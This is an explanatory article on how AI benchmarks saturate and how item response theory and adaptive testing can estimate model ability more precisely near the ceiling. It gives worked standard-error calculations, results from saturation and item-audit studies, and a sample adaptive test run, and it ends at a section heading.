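# Adaptive and open-ended test designs for AI systems that outgrow fixed benchmarks

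## What a ceiling effect is and how AI benchmarks reach it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Each separately marked question or task is called an item. The score is usually the share of items a model gets right, and developers publish it when they release a model. Benchmarks are popular because they are cheap to run and because different groups can compare their results when they test models on the same items.

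A test can separate stronger test takers from weaker ones as long as its items are hard enough. If engineering students take an arithmetic test meant for ten-year-olds, nearly all of them will get full marks, even if their mathematical ability differs a great deal. This is a ceiling effect, in which test takers score so near the maximum that their scores no longer show real differences between them. AI researchers call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models.

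Scores on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, rose from near chance to near the ceiling in about five years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4%, when guessing alone would earn 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

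Benchmark scores can rise because models improve or because of contamination, which is a model's exposure before the test to the test items, near copies of them or their source. Language models learn from enormous quantities of web text, and public benchmarks are on the web. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. Readers cannot tell from a score alone how much of it comes from recall.

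### Why a high score carries little information

Suppose two models sit a 500-item benchmark and score 97% and 98%. Five answers separate them, 485 against 490. The 500 items are only a sample of the questions that the benchmark's makers could have asked, and a different 500 would have produced slightly different scores. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. For a score *s* on *n* items it is

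SE = √( *s*(1 − *s*) / *n* )

which gives 0.76 percentage points for the weaker model and 0.63 for the stronger. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.99 points. So the one-point gap is about one standard error wide, and the usual convention asks for about two (1.96, for 95% confidence) before anyone treats a gap as real. With the same two scores, the benchmark would need nearly 1,900 items to get there.

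That calculation treats the models as if they had taken different tests. Because they took the same one, an analyst can compare them item by item, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Only the items on which the models disagree then matter. In the best case for the stronger model, it gets everything right that the weaker model does, plus five more. If the two were equally good, five disagreements would all fall on one side with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. This just misses the customary 5% standard, and any other pattern of errors with the same five-item lead misses it by more. Averaging each model's results over repeated answers helps, and according to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), combining averaging with pairing can reveal differences several times smaller. But averaging only removes the randomness in the models' answers, without adding items that are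 difficult for either model.

Oddly, the noise is not larger near the top of the scale. A model at 50% on 500 items has a standard error of 2.2 points, about three times that of a model at 97%. What shrinks faster is the room for a difference to appear. Imagine a new model that makes half as many mistakes as its predecessor. If the predecessor scored 50%, the new model scores 75%, a gain of 125 items and more than eight standard errors. If the predecessor scored 98%, the new model scores 99%. That is a gain of five items, or 1.3 standard errors, and the improvement is nearly invisible. (Item response theory, a branch of test statistics, makes the point exact with a quantity called information.)

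Real evaluations are often noisier than the formula implies. Most language models choose their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models' scores, reports that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. Standard errors that account for related answers can be more than three times as large as those that treat every answer as independent.

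Wrong answer keys lower the ceiling. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts re-check 5,700 MMLU items, 100 from each subject. They found keys that marked the wrong option, items with two right options or none, and questions that made no sense without a missing text. They found flaws in 57% of the sampled virology items and estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU items are flawed.

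A model that knew every answer would therefore score about 93.5%. The true limit is probably a little higher, since a model can still get credit on some flawed items. If two options are right, for example, it may happen to choose the one in the key. Lee puts the practical maximum at about 93% and reports that frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, which Lee considers narrow enough for the differences to be random noise. That seems too strong if sampling error is the only source of noise, because MMLU has roughly 14,000 test items and its standard error near the top is only about a quarter of a point. The flawed items are a bigger concern, because their share of the test is larger than the five-point range of the leading models' scores.

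Rankings can change once the flawed items are removed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led Llama 3.1 405B by 60% to 57% on all virology items but trailed it by 91% to 93% on the sound ones. This reversal is weak evidence, because the sample held only 43 sound virology items and the new lead amounts to a single answer. The results for professional law and formal logic are more revealing, since models did at least as well on the flawed items as on the sound ones. Knowledge of the subject should not help a model match a wrong answer key, so Gema and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised the items. By the same reasoning, a score well above 93.5% on MMLU would be better evidence of contamination than of ability.

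### How many benchmarks have saturated

Most accounts of saturation are anecdotes about famous tests. Akhtar and colleagues instead tried to count how many benchmarks are saturated. They took 60 text-based benchmarks, mostly ones that major developers use in their own reports, and coded 14 properties of each, such as its age, its size and who wrote the items.

Under one definition, a benchmark is saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest level that seems attainable. If the top models are bunched well below that level, the benchmark has stagnated, and a better kind of model may spread the scores out again. The definition does not depend on human performance, since models can pass the human level and still differ measurably from one another.

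To put a number on this, the researchers take the gap between the best model and the fifth best, divide it by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio *R*, and compute

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

The index *S* is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large. The standard error follows the formula above, but with the square root of the number of items in place of the number itself, so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the results. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The modified standard error is 3.4 points, *R* is 0.30 and *S* is 0.92.

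The square root affects the result substantially. With all 500 items in the formula, the standard error falls to 0.7 points and the index for MATH-500 drops to 0.14, which would count as low saturation on the study's scale. The gap would still be only 1.4 standard errors wide, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for the study's other worked cases.

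| Benchmark | Items | Gap between 1st and 5th model (points) | Published index | Index with the full item count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

Akhtar and colleagues ran this check across their whole sample. The ranking of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The ranking is therefore fairly trustworthy, but the headline count of 29 benchmarks out of 60 with an index of 0.7 or more, 14 of them at 0.9 or more, is less reliable. The count also includes some benchmarks where scores have stagnated below the ceiling, because the index does not account for how high the scores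 are. On LiveBench, for example, the leading models were bunched at about 79%.

Older benchmarks are somewhat more likely to be saturated. The share that are saturated rises from 42.9% among those released in the past two years to 54.5% among those more than five years old, though this trend is not statistically significant by itself. In a regression that included all the properties, age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Part of the effect of size is built in, because the index uses the number of items to calculate the noise. Popularity, measured by citations, was not a significant predictor after controlling for age.

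Several popular safeguards against saturation made no detectable difference. Benchmarks with free-form answers saturated about as often as multiple-choice ones, and benchmarks built from templates saturated about as often as those with individually written items. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months newer on average, which explains most of the advantage.

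The finding that drew most attention was that keeping test data private did not protect a benchmark from saturation. Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a real benefit, but the researchers reasonably suggest that developers can optimise for a familiar style of question without seeing the hidden items. Having experts write or select the items did seem to help. Expert-made benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, but the groups differed in age overall, and the study does not fully separate the effects of age and curation. ARC-AGI was one of its examples of an expert-made benchmark that had resisted saturation.

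### From 24% to 91% in a year

ARC-AGI is a family of visual puzzles devised by the researcher François Chollet. The test taker works out an unfamiliar rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the 2025 contest on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, reports that 1,455 teams took part and the best entry solved 24% of the private set. No team won the grand prize, which required 85%.

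The organisers released the 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on the private set and that three other teams also passed 85%. *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same score for Chen's system. This leaves less than nine percentage points for improvement, and a replacement, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027.

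Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation because the items were hidden and the systems ran offline. But the entrants knew exactly what kind of puzzle to expect and had a year to build for it. This fits the suspicion that hiding a test's items doesn't stop entrants from tailoring systems to its format. It also means that the 91% result came from systems made for these puzzles, so it is weaker evidence of what a general-purpose model can do.

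### What a ceiling spoils, and what a better test needs

How much a ceiling matters depends on what the test is for. A ceiling prevents people who want to rank current models, say to choose one to buy, from telling the leaders apart. They can fix this fairly easily by giving all the candidates a harder test and discarding the old scores.

Near a ceiling, steady improvement looks like a slowdown, which is a problem for anyone tracking growth over years. The best-known MMLU scores rose by 42.5 points between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and by 3.8 points between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, but this does not show that progress slowed by a factor of eleven. A harder test can measure differences between strong models again, but it starts a new series of scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a successor to MMLU, the top score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. As Lee points out, there is no obvious way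 to put those scores on the same scale as MMLU's.

A ceiling effect does the most harm when a developer or regulator wants to show that a model falls below a danger threshold, for instance that it could not guide a novice through making a biological weapon. This requires an upper bound on the model's ability. A low score on a sufficiently hard test provides one, as long as the model performed as well as it could. A near-perfect score on an easier test provides only a lower bound, because the model's ability could be slightly or far beyond what the test can measure. The evaluation organisation METR had the same problem with a measure that does not focus on dangerous skills. METR measures ability by the length of task a model can complete, and it estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because the model had solved some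 of METR's hardest tasks.

A replacement for the fixed benchmark therefore needs stable scores as well as harder items. Scores are stable if repeated measurements of the same model agree. Sampling noise and the software around the model can both make them vary. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer interactive test, under the standard setup and 100% with an adapter that carried its reasoning from one move to the next.

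It also needs comparability, so that scores from different dates mean the same thing, and contamination resistance, so that prior exposure to the items doesn't affect the score. These requirements conflict. A fixed benchmark is easy to compare across years because its items never change, but the longer they stay the same, the more likely models are to have seen them. New items every month would remove most of that exposure, but a higher score might then only mean that this month's items were easier.

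## How item response theory puts models and items on one scale

A percentage score depends on both how strong the model is and how easy the items are. If a model scores 80% on one set of questions and 70% on another, the scores alone do not show whether the model did worse or the second set was harder. Item response theory separates the two influences by estimating an ability for every test taker and a difficulty for every item, both on the same scale.

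Item response theory grew out of educational testing. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published its simplest version in 1960. In 1968 a textbook by Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores*, included a more flexible version by Allan Birnbaum. Most AI researchers who use the theory now work with Birnbaum's version or an extension of it. All versions start from a table with one row per model and one column per item, with a 1 in each cell for a right answer and a 0 for a wrong one.

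### The item curve

In Rasch's version, the one-parameter logistic model, a test taker with ability θ answers an item of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*)))

An AI model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success on that item. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units, and 95% at three. Plotting the chance of success against ability gives an S-shaped line called the item curve. A harder item has the same curve, shifted to the right.

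The formula is easier to interpret in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. One extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7 (the number e) on every item. If we divide one model's odds on an item by another's, the item's difficulty cancels and the result depends only on the difference in ability. An analyst can therefore compare models that took different items, as long as all those items are already on the scale.

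Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, explains that in Rasch's version, the number of right answers contains all the information in the data about a model's ability, so it doesn't matter which items the model got right. Conversely, if the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, the count can be a complete summary only when the curve has this logistic shape. People who treat percentage correct as a full measure of ability are therefore relying on Rasch's version, usually without checking that it fits.

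Often it doesn't, because some items separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. Birnbaum's two-parameter model adds a discrimination *a*, which sets the steepness of the curve:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

One unit above an item's difficulty, the chance of success is 62% if *a* is 0.5 and 95% if *a* is 3. A right answer on a sharply discriminating item now counts for more, so two models with the same accuracy can get different abilities, as Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out. Difficulty matters less here than one might expect. If two models take the same test, the one that solves the hard items and misses the easy ones gets no bonus over one that does the reverse, provided the discriminations of their right answers add up to the same total. (Odd patterns like these are still useful for detecting leaked items.)

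On a multiple-choice test, even a very weak model gets some items right by guessing. The three-parameter model therefore adds a floor *c*:

P = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

With four options, *c* is about 0.25, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time. A four-parameter version also lowers the top of the curve from 1 to a ceiling *d*. The ceiling was originally meant to allow for careless slips by able people, but it is also useful for finding wrong answer keys.

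All four versions usually rest on the same three assumptions. The first is that a single ability explains performance on all the items. The second is local independence: once we know a model's ability, its answer to one item does not help predict its answer to another. The probability of a model's full set of answers is then the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. Items that share a reading passage or a prompt template can violate local independence. The third assumption is that a more able model is never less likely to succeed on an item. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) treats this as the key assumption, whichever formula an analyst picks.

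### Estimating abilities and difficulties from the table

If the item parameters are known, the maximum-likelihood estimate of a model's ability is the value of θ that makes its answers most probable. In the two-parameter version, this is the θ at which the expected score, with each item weighted by its discrimination, equals the observed score weighted the same way. If the abilities are known instead, the same method estimates the difficulties and discriminations.

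Usually neither the models' abilities nor the item parameters are known. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) describes a common method for estimating both. It starts from rough values, then alternates between improving the ability estimates with the item parameters held fixed and improving the item parameters with the abilities held fixed, until the estimates stop changing much. The result may not be the best solution, because the formula multiplies unknown discriminations by unknown abilities.

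Each added model provides more data about the items but also introduces another unknown ability, so the item estimates can stay biased however many models the analyst adds. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) avoids this by averaging over a distribution of abilities when it estimates the items. It applies the two-parameter model to about 14 million answers, from 1,000 open-weight models on all 14,042 MMLU items. Few AI evaluations include close to that many models.

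### How much an item narrows the estimate

Write *y* = 1 for a right answer and *y* = 0 for a wrong one. For a single item, the logarithm of the likelihood is

ℓ(θ) = *y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the chance of success. In the two-parameter model, *p* rises with ability at the rate *a p*(1 − *p*), so the slope of ℓ simplifies to *a*(*y* − *p*). Differentiating once more gives −*a*²*p*(1 − *p*). The size of this second derivative shows how sharply the likelihood curves. A sharp peak narrows down the ability, while a flat one leaves many values plausible. Fisher information is the expected size of the curvature:

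I(θ) = *a*²*p*(1 − *p*)

Because of local independence, the information from separate items adds up. For a reasonably long test, the standard error of the estimated ability is about

SE = 1 / √(total information)

When an item with *a* = 1.5 is at the model's level, the model has a 0.5 chance of success and the item's information is 2.25 × 0.25, or 0.56. If the item is three units too easy, the chance of success rises to 0.989 and the information falls to 0.024. A hundred well-matched items give a standard error of 0.13, compared with 0.64 for a hundred of the easy ones. The table shows how quickly this loss of information grows.

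| How far the items lie below the model (units) | Chance of success | Information per item | SE of ability, 100 items | SE of percentage score, 100 items | Items needed to match 100 well-placed ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 0.13 | 5.0 points | 100 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.34 | 0.17 | 3.9 points | 168 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.10 | 0.31 | 2.1 points | 553 |
| 3 | 98.9% | 0.024 | 0.64 | 1.0 point | 2,301 |
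| 4 | 99.8% | 0.006 | 1.34 | 0.5 points | 10,136 |

The two columns of standard errors show how the ceiling effect arises. As the items get too easy for a model, its percentage score varies less, but its ability becomes harder to estimate. From the first row to the fourth, the standard error of the score shrinks by a factor of nearly five, while the standard error of the ability estimate grows by the same factor.

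High discrimination also has a drawback. An item with *a* = 3 gives nine times as much information at its own level as an item with *a* = 1, but three units away from that level, the item with *a* = 1 gives about 40 times as much as the item with *a* = 3. A test made of highly discriminating items can therefore work well for today's models but soon give little information about more capable ones.

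Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, found something similar when they analysed 11 benchmarks with 41,871 items. Strong models' scores barely differed on the 1,000 most discriminating items, because those items mainly separated strong models from weak ones. Picking items by information worked much better, and adaptive tests use the same idea.

Guessing also reduces how much an item reveals about a model's ability. If a model has a 25% chance of guessing the well-matched item correctly, the item's information in the example drops from 0.56 to 0.34. This is a reason to prefer free-form answers to multiple choice, even though free-form benchmarks do not seem to saturate any later.

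### Perfect scores and unsolved items

If a model gets every item right, maximum likelihood estimation gives no finite value for its ability θ. The likelihood is then a product of success probabilities that all keep rising with θ, so a higher θ always fits better. If a model gets every item wrong, the likelihood keeps rising as θ falls, so there is again no finite estimate.

Software can still report an ability estimate for a perfect score, usually because the analyst has specified in advance which abilities are plausible. Suppose a model solves all of 100 items with *a* = 1.5 and difficulty 0. If the analyst assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable ability is about 2.7. If the assumed standard deviation is 2, the same answers give an estimate of about 3.4.

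A perfect score sets a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound. A model with ability 2.3 would get all 100 items right only 5% of the time, so an ability below 2.3 is implausible.

If no model solves an item, its estimated difficulty grows without bound, and two unsolved items look identical in the response table even if one is far harder. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) included proof tasks that no model could solve at the time. Such tasks leave room for progress, but response data cannot rank them by difficulty until a model solves some of them.

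Items that every model solves are just as uninformative, and they are more common. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models on seven benchmarks. They dropped 1,685 items, about 8% of the total, because every generative model gave the same answer, usually the right one. They also kept the estimated difficulties between −2 and 2 to prevent them from diverging, so the highest values in their results partly reflect that limit.

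*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that item response theory cannot predict performance on an item that was not part of the estimation. Evaluators have to give a new item to several models, or judge its difficulty another way, before they can place it on the scale.

### Whether equal steps are equal gains

The scale has no natural zero or unit. The predictions stay the same if we add 5 to every ability and difficulty, or if we double every ability and difficulty and halve every discrimination. Analysts therefore choose a convention. Land and Bikel, for example, set the average ability to about 0 and the standard deviation to about 1. Under this convention, an unchanged model's ability score can rise or fall when researchers add other models to the comparison. An ability of 3 in one study need not match an ability of 3 in another unless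 researchers have linked the two scales.

In Rasch's version, moving from 1 to 2 on the scale is as large an improvement as moving from 2 to 3, in the sense that each step multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every item. In the two-parameter version, the factor differs from item to item, so a one-unit improvement means different things on different items.

The analyst also chooses the shape of the curve. If we stretched the top half of the ability scale and bent every item curve to match, all the predictions would stay the same, so the data could not show which scale was right. The stretched scale is ruled out only because the analyst chose the logistic curve.

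Capability indices apply the same curve to whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that benchmark scores tend to follow a roughly S-shaped path as computing power grows and over time. This is a sensible reason to choose a convenient scale, but it doesn't show that equal steps on the scale are equal gains in capability.

The Stanford AIMS Lab argues that AI researchers can test for an equal-step scale better than people who test humans can. People remember questions they have seen, so an examiner gets only one usable answer per person and question. Researchers can put the same question to a language model hundreds of times in separate sessions and directly estimate the model's chance of answering correctly. They can then check whether these chances, tabulated by model and question, have the structure that an equal-step scale requires.

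One such check, called double cancellation, takes three models (A, B and C) and three items. Suppose A does at least as well on item 2 as B does on item 1, and B does at least as well on item 3 as C does on item 2. If success depends only on ability minus difficulty, adding the two inequalities cancels B's ability and item 2's difficulty, so A must do at least as well on item 3 as C does on item 1. If A clearly does worse, no set of abilities and difficulties can reproduce the table, whatever the shape of the curve.

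Passing the test would be real evidence that the scale has equal steps, though an analyst can nearly always force a pass by deleting enough awkward items. A pass would also only concern success on these questions, so if the benchmark had leaked into the training data, the scale might have equal steps but measure memorisation. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that all the available measures are related to AI capability without being identical to it, so none of them offers a good vertical axis for a graph of progress. This objection is a much bigger problem for claims about speed than for rankings, because we need equal steps to say that progress doubled between two years, but not to say that one model is better than another.

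### Too few models, or models in clusters

Exam boards typically have many more test takers than questions, while AI benchmarks have thousands of items and perhaps a few dozen models. We can estimate a model's ability more precisely when it has answered more items, and an item's difficulty more precisely when more models have answered it.

If every model's ability equals an item's difficulty, the item's discrimination is 1.5 and all the abilities are known, the information formula gives a standard error for the difficulty of 0.38 with 12 models, 0.12 with 114 and 0.04 with 1,000. These are best-case figures. Real errors are larger because most models' abilities are far from the item's difficulty and the other parameters must be estimated too. Testing the same 12 models repeatedly does not solve this. Takayama and Shimizu point out that repetition reduces the noise in each model's answers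 but does not add new test takers.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how much these problems matter. They used item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks to generate artificial tables of answers from three common response models. Because they knew the true values, they could check how well four estimation tools recovered them across 18,000 simulated conditions.

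Two of the tools are classical. Marginal maximum likelihood averages over an assumed distribution of abilities, and Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible parameter sets. The other two scale more easily. One is variational inference, which fits a simpler approximation, and the other is a neural network that Zhou and colleagues introduced for this purpose.

The classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable ones still ran, but they could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a normal distribution. Such non-normal distributions are common because language models often come in clusters, with small models at one end and frontier models at the other.

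An item's difficulty can be hard to estimate when the tested models' abilities are clustered. Suppose all the models have abilities near −2 or near 2. If the weak ones all miss an item and the strong ones all solve it, its difficulty could be almost anywhere in between, so the data are of little use for predicting whether a new model of medium ability will solve it.

These simulations were also easier than real use because the artificial answers came from the kind of response model that the tools were trying to fit. The failures therefore came from estimation alone, while real answers also break some of the model's assumptions.

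The results cast doubt on some of the earlier findings of Zhou and colleagues, who estimated four parameters for each item from the answers of only 12 models, or three answers per parameter. They checked their estimates by repeating the analysis on random subsets of the items, and the new estimates had correlations of 0.74 to 0.95 with the originals. But every subset used the same 12 models, so the check could not test how the estimates would change with different models.

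### Finding faulty items

Item analysis is more dependable for finding mistakes in a benchmark. If strong models get an item wrong more often than weak ones, the answer key may be wrong. This pattern is often visible even when the item's exact difficulty is unclear.

The simplest check of an item is whether success on it correlates positively with the score on the rest of the test. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab, one audit applied this and related statistics to nine benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K (a set of school-level word problems). Human experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious items and, in the best case, confirmed that 42 were invalid.

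Land and Bikel's method uses the ceiling *d* from the four-parameter model. They fit each item twice, once with the ceiling at 1, so that very able models nearly always choose the answer in the key, and once with it at 0, so that they almost never do. If the second curve fits the answers better, they flag the item for review.

The method flagged 874 items. Of these, 81% had a wrong key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the other items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled. In one case, the key favoured a reply stating that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan. Some errors came from mechanical rules for writing the keys, and others had carried over unnoticed from an older benchmark to a newer one.

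These percentages rely mainly on GPT-5.4, which judged the items after reading arguments from other models. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models tested, but removing its answers hardly changed the list. A mistake that most strong models share would be harder to rule out. The method also needs a fairly large group of models. Precision among the 100 most suspicious items was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with 7.

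A difficult item can look faulty when weak models guess at random and stronger models choose the same tempting wrong answer, because success then falls as ability rises even though the answer key is right. Land and Bikel think this explains the six items their method flagged in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions checked by experts. They recommend using the flags to decide which items to review, rather than changing answer keys automatically.

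This ambiguity affects two of Zhou and colleagues' conclusions. They found that GPQA Diamond had one of the lowest average ceilings of their 11 benchmarks and suspected that badly designed questions were the cause. But Land and Bikel used a larger and newer set of models and flagged only 4% of its items. Many of the questions were probably too hard for the models in the earlier study.

Zhou and colleagues also reported that the hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1, while top models had abilities above 3. If that were right, even the hardest items would provide little information about the best models. However, the four-parameter model can account for strong models missing an item by lowering the item's ceiling instead of raising its difficulty, so the difficulty estimates may understate how hard some items are.

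Correcting a benchmark can change its rankings, although the effect is easy to exaggerate. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 8.8% of GSM8K items are faulty and that DeepSeek-R1 moved from ninth to second among 11 models after those items were removed. Its score rose from 80.9% to 94.6%. Removal alone cannot explain this, because even if DeepSeek-R1 had failed every deleted item, its score would have risen to only 88.7%, enough for seventh place. Corrected marking may explain the rest, since one known fault was that the marking rejected "$7.00" but accepted "$7".

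### Models are not independent test takers

Exam boards try out questions on many pupils who mostly learned separately. Language models, however, share training text, and some are modified copies of others. They are also not a random sample, since researchers include whichever models are available to them.

Land and Bikel excluded near-duplicate models, so no two had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more. Some correlation is harmless, because two able models will both get the easy items right. But even a small correlation that remains after accounting for ability is a problem. If the models' leftover errors on an item had an average correlation of just 0.05, 114 models would provide only about as much information as 17 independent ones. Land and Bikel accept that their effective number of models is below 114 and that their results are less certain than the fitted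 statistical model implies.

Jo and Wilson have a more basic objection. Response models treat errors as random noise, but a language model's errors also depend systematically on the wording of the question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context. A benchmark normally contains only one wording of each question. If that wording happens to suit one family of models, researchers can't use the table to separate its effect from ability.

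It isn't always clear what counts as the test taker. The Stanford AIMS Lab notes that in tests of AI agents, performance depends on the software around the model as much as on the model. GPT-6.2 Astra with and without its ARC-AGI-3 adapter would need separate rows in the table.

The assumption of a single ability is doubtful as well. Land and Bikel found that reward models, which developers train to judge other models' answers, did better on preference questions than their overall ability predicted and worse on factual ones. The differences were typically 0.2 to 0.5 units, and differences near 0.5 are several times the standard error of a well-matched 100-item test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study of 192 models and more than 5,000 safety questions, treats the number of underlying abilities as an empirical question.

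Defenders of item response theory reasonably argue that the models taking a test need not be a random sample if Rasch's version of the theory fits the data. In that case, the comparison between two items does not depend on which models took them, so the models only need to cover a good range of ability. But *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* warns that in practice the item parameters depend on the population of test takers. A useful check would be to estimate the item difficulties separately from two unrelated families of models and see whether the estimates agree.

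Researchers can partly address the objection about wording, too, by asking each question in several natural phrasings and averaging the results, which is how Jo and Wilson suggest defining the ability. They can also narrow their claims, as Takayama and Shimizu do when they use "ability" to mean performance on a particular kind of benchmark under a particular procedure, and explicitly not general intelligence.

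Some evidence also suggests that the theory works despite its false assumptions. Land and Bikel hid a random 10% of the answers, fitted the response model to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. Their average prediction error (log-loss) was 0.271, compared with 0.339 for predictions based only on each item's average success rate. But the hidden answers came from AI models whose other answers had been used in the fit. Predicting the answers of a new model with a different kind of training is harder, and it matters most for a test meant to last.

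## Adaptive testing: choosing the next item from the last answers

An item gives the most information about a model that has roughly an even chance of solving it, so no fixed test suits weak and strong models equally well. In an adaptive test, each item depends on the answers so far. A right answer usually leads to a harder item and a wrong answer to an easier one, so every model soon gets items near its level. Some licensing exams for nurses and doctors work this way.

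Adaptive testing could make AI evaluation cheaper, because each model answers far fewer items, and it could also postpone the ceiling effect. The evidence that it lowers costs is much stronger than the evidence that it postpones the ceiling effect.

### The steps of an adaptive test

An adaptive test needs a calibrated item bank, a set of items whose difficulty and discrimination analysts have already estimated from other test takers' answers. Those values stay fixed during the test, so the only unknown is the ability θ of the model being tested.

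Before the first answer, the software has only a prior distribution g(θ), which describes how likely each ability is for a test taker that nobody has tested yet. Analysts usually choose a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a typical test opens with an item of average difficulty. After each answer, the software updates the distribution:

g(θ | answers) ∝ g(θ) × ∏ pᵢ^yᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − yᵢ)

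Here pᵢ is the chance of success on item *i* and yᵢ is the answer, scored 1 or 0 as before. Some tests use the peak of the updated distribution as the ability estimate, and others use its mean. Unlike maximum likelihood, both give a finite estimate even when every answer so far is right.

The software then calculates how much information each unused item would give at the current estimate and picks the one that would give the most. If all the items discriminate equally well, this is the one whose difficulty is closest to the estimate. Otherwise, the software may pick a more discriminating item whose difficulty is slightly further from the estimate. The test ends after a set number of items or once the standard error falls below a threshold.

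Three recent studies applied this procedure to language models, with differences in design that affect the results. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) followed models through their training. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested finished models with a system called ATLAS. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 38 models questions from a Chinese medical exam.

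| | Fluid Benchmarking | ATLAS | Medical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the item parameters | 102 language models | 3,467 to 4,680 language models, depending on the benchmark | More than 40,000 medical students |
| First item | Always the same | Difficulty closest to 0 | Random |
| Next item | The most informative | Random choice among the five most informative | The most informative |
| End of the test | After a set number of items, from 10 to 500 | Standard error of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, after 30 to 500 items | Standard error of about 0.3 |

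The random choice in ATLAS slightly reduces the information gained from each item but keeps a few excellent items from appearing in nearly every test.

### Six items for one model

The following run uses an imaginary bank with one item at every tenth of a unit of difficulty, all with a discrimination of 1.5. The prior is the standard normal distribution, so the estimate starts at 0 with a standard error of 1. Each answer updates the distribution, and its peak becomes the new estimate.

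| Item | Difficulty | Answer | New ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | Right | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Right | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.9 | Wrong | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.6 | Right | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.8 | Right | 1.03 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 1.0 | Wrong | 0.85 | 0.49 |

The first two answers move the estimate by 0.49 and 0.38, and the last two by about 0.2 each. After six items, the standard error has halved. The same model would almost certainly have solved all six items if their difficulty had been −2, so the standard error would have been about 0.92.

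The standard error falls more slowly from here. Reaching 0.3 would take at least 13 more items, and reaching 0.1 would take more than 170, even if every item matched the model perfectly. More discriminating items would reduce these numbers.

The model got four of its six items right, but a much stronger model might do the same on harder items, so comparisons between models should use the ability estimates.

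### Ceilings in health questionnaires

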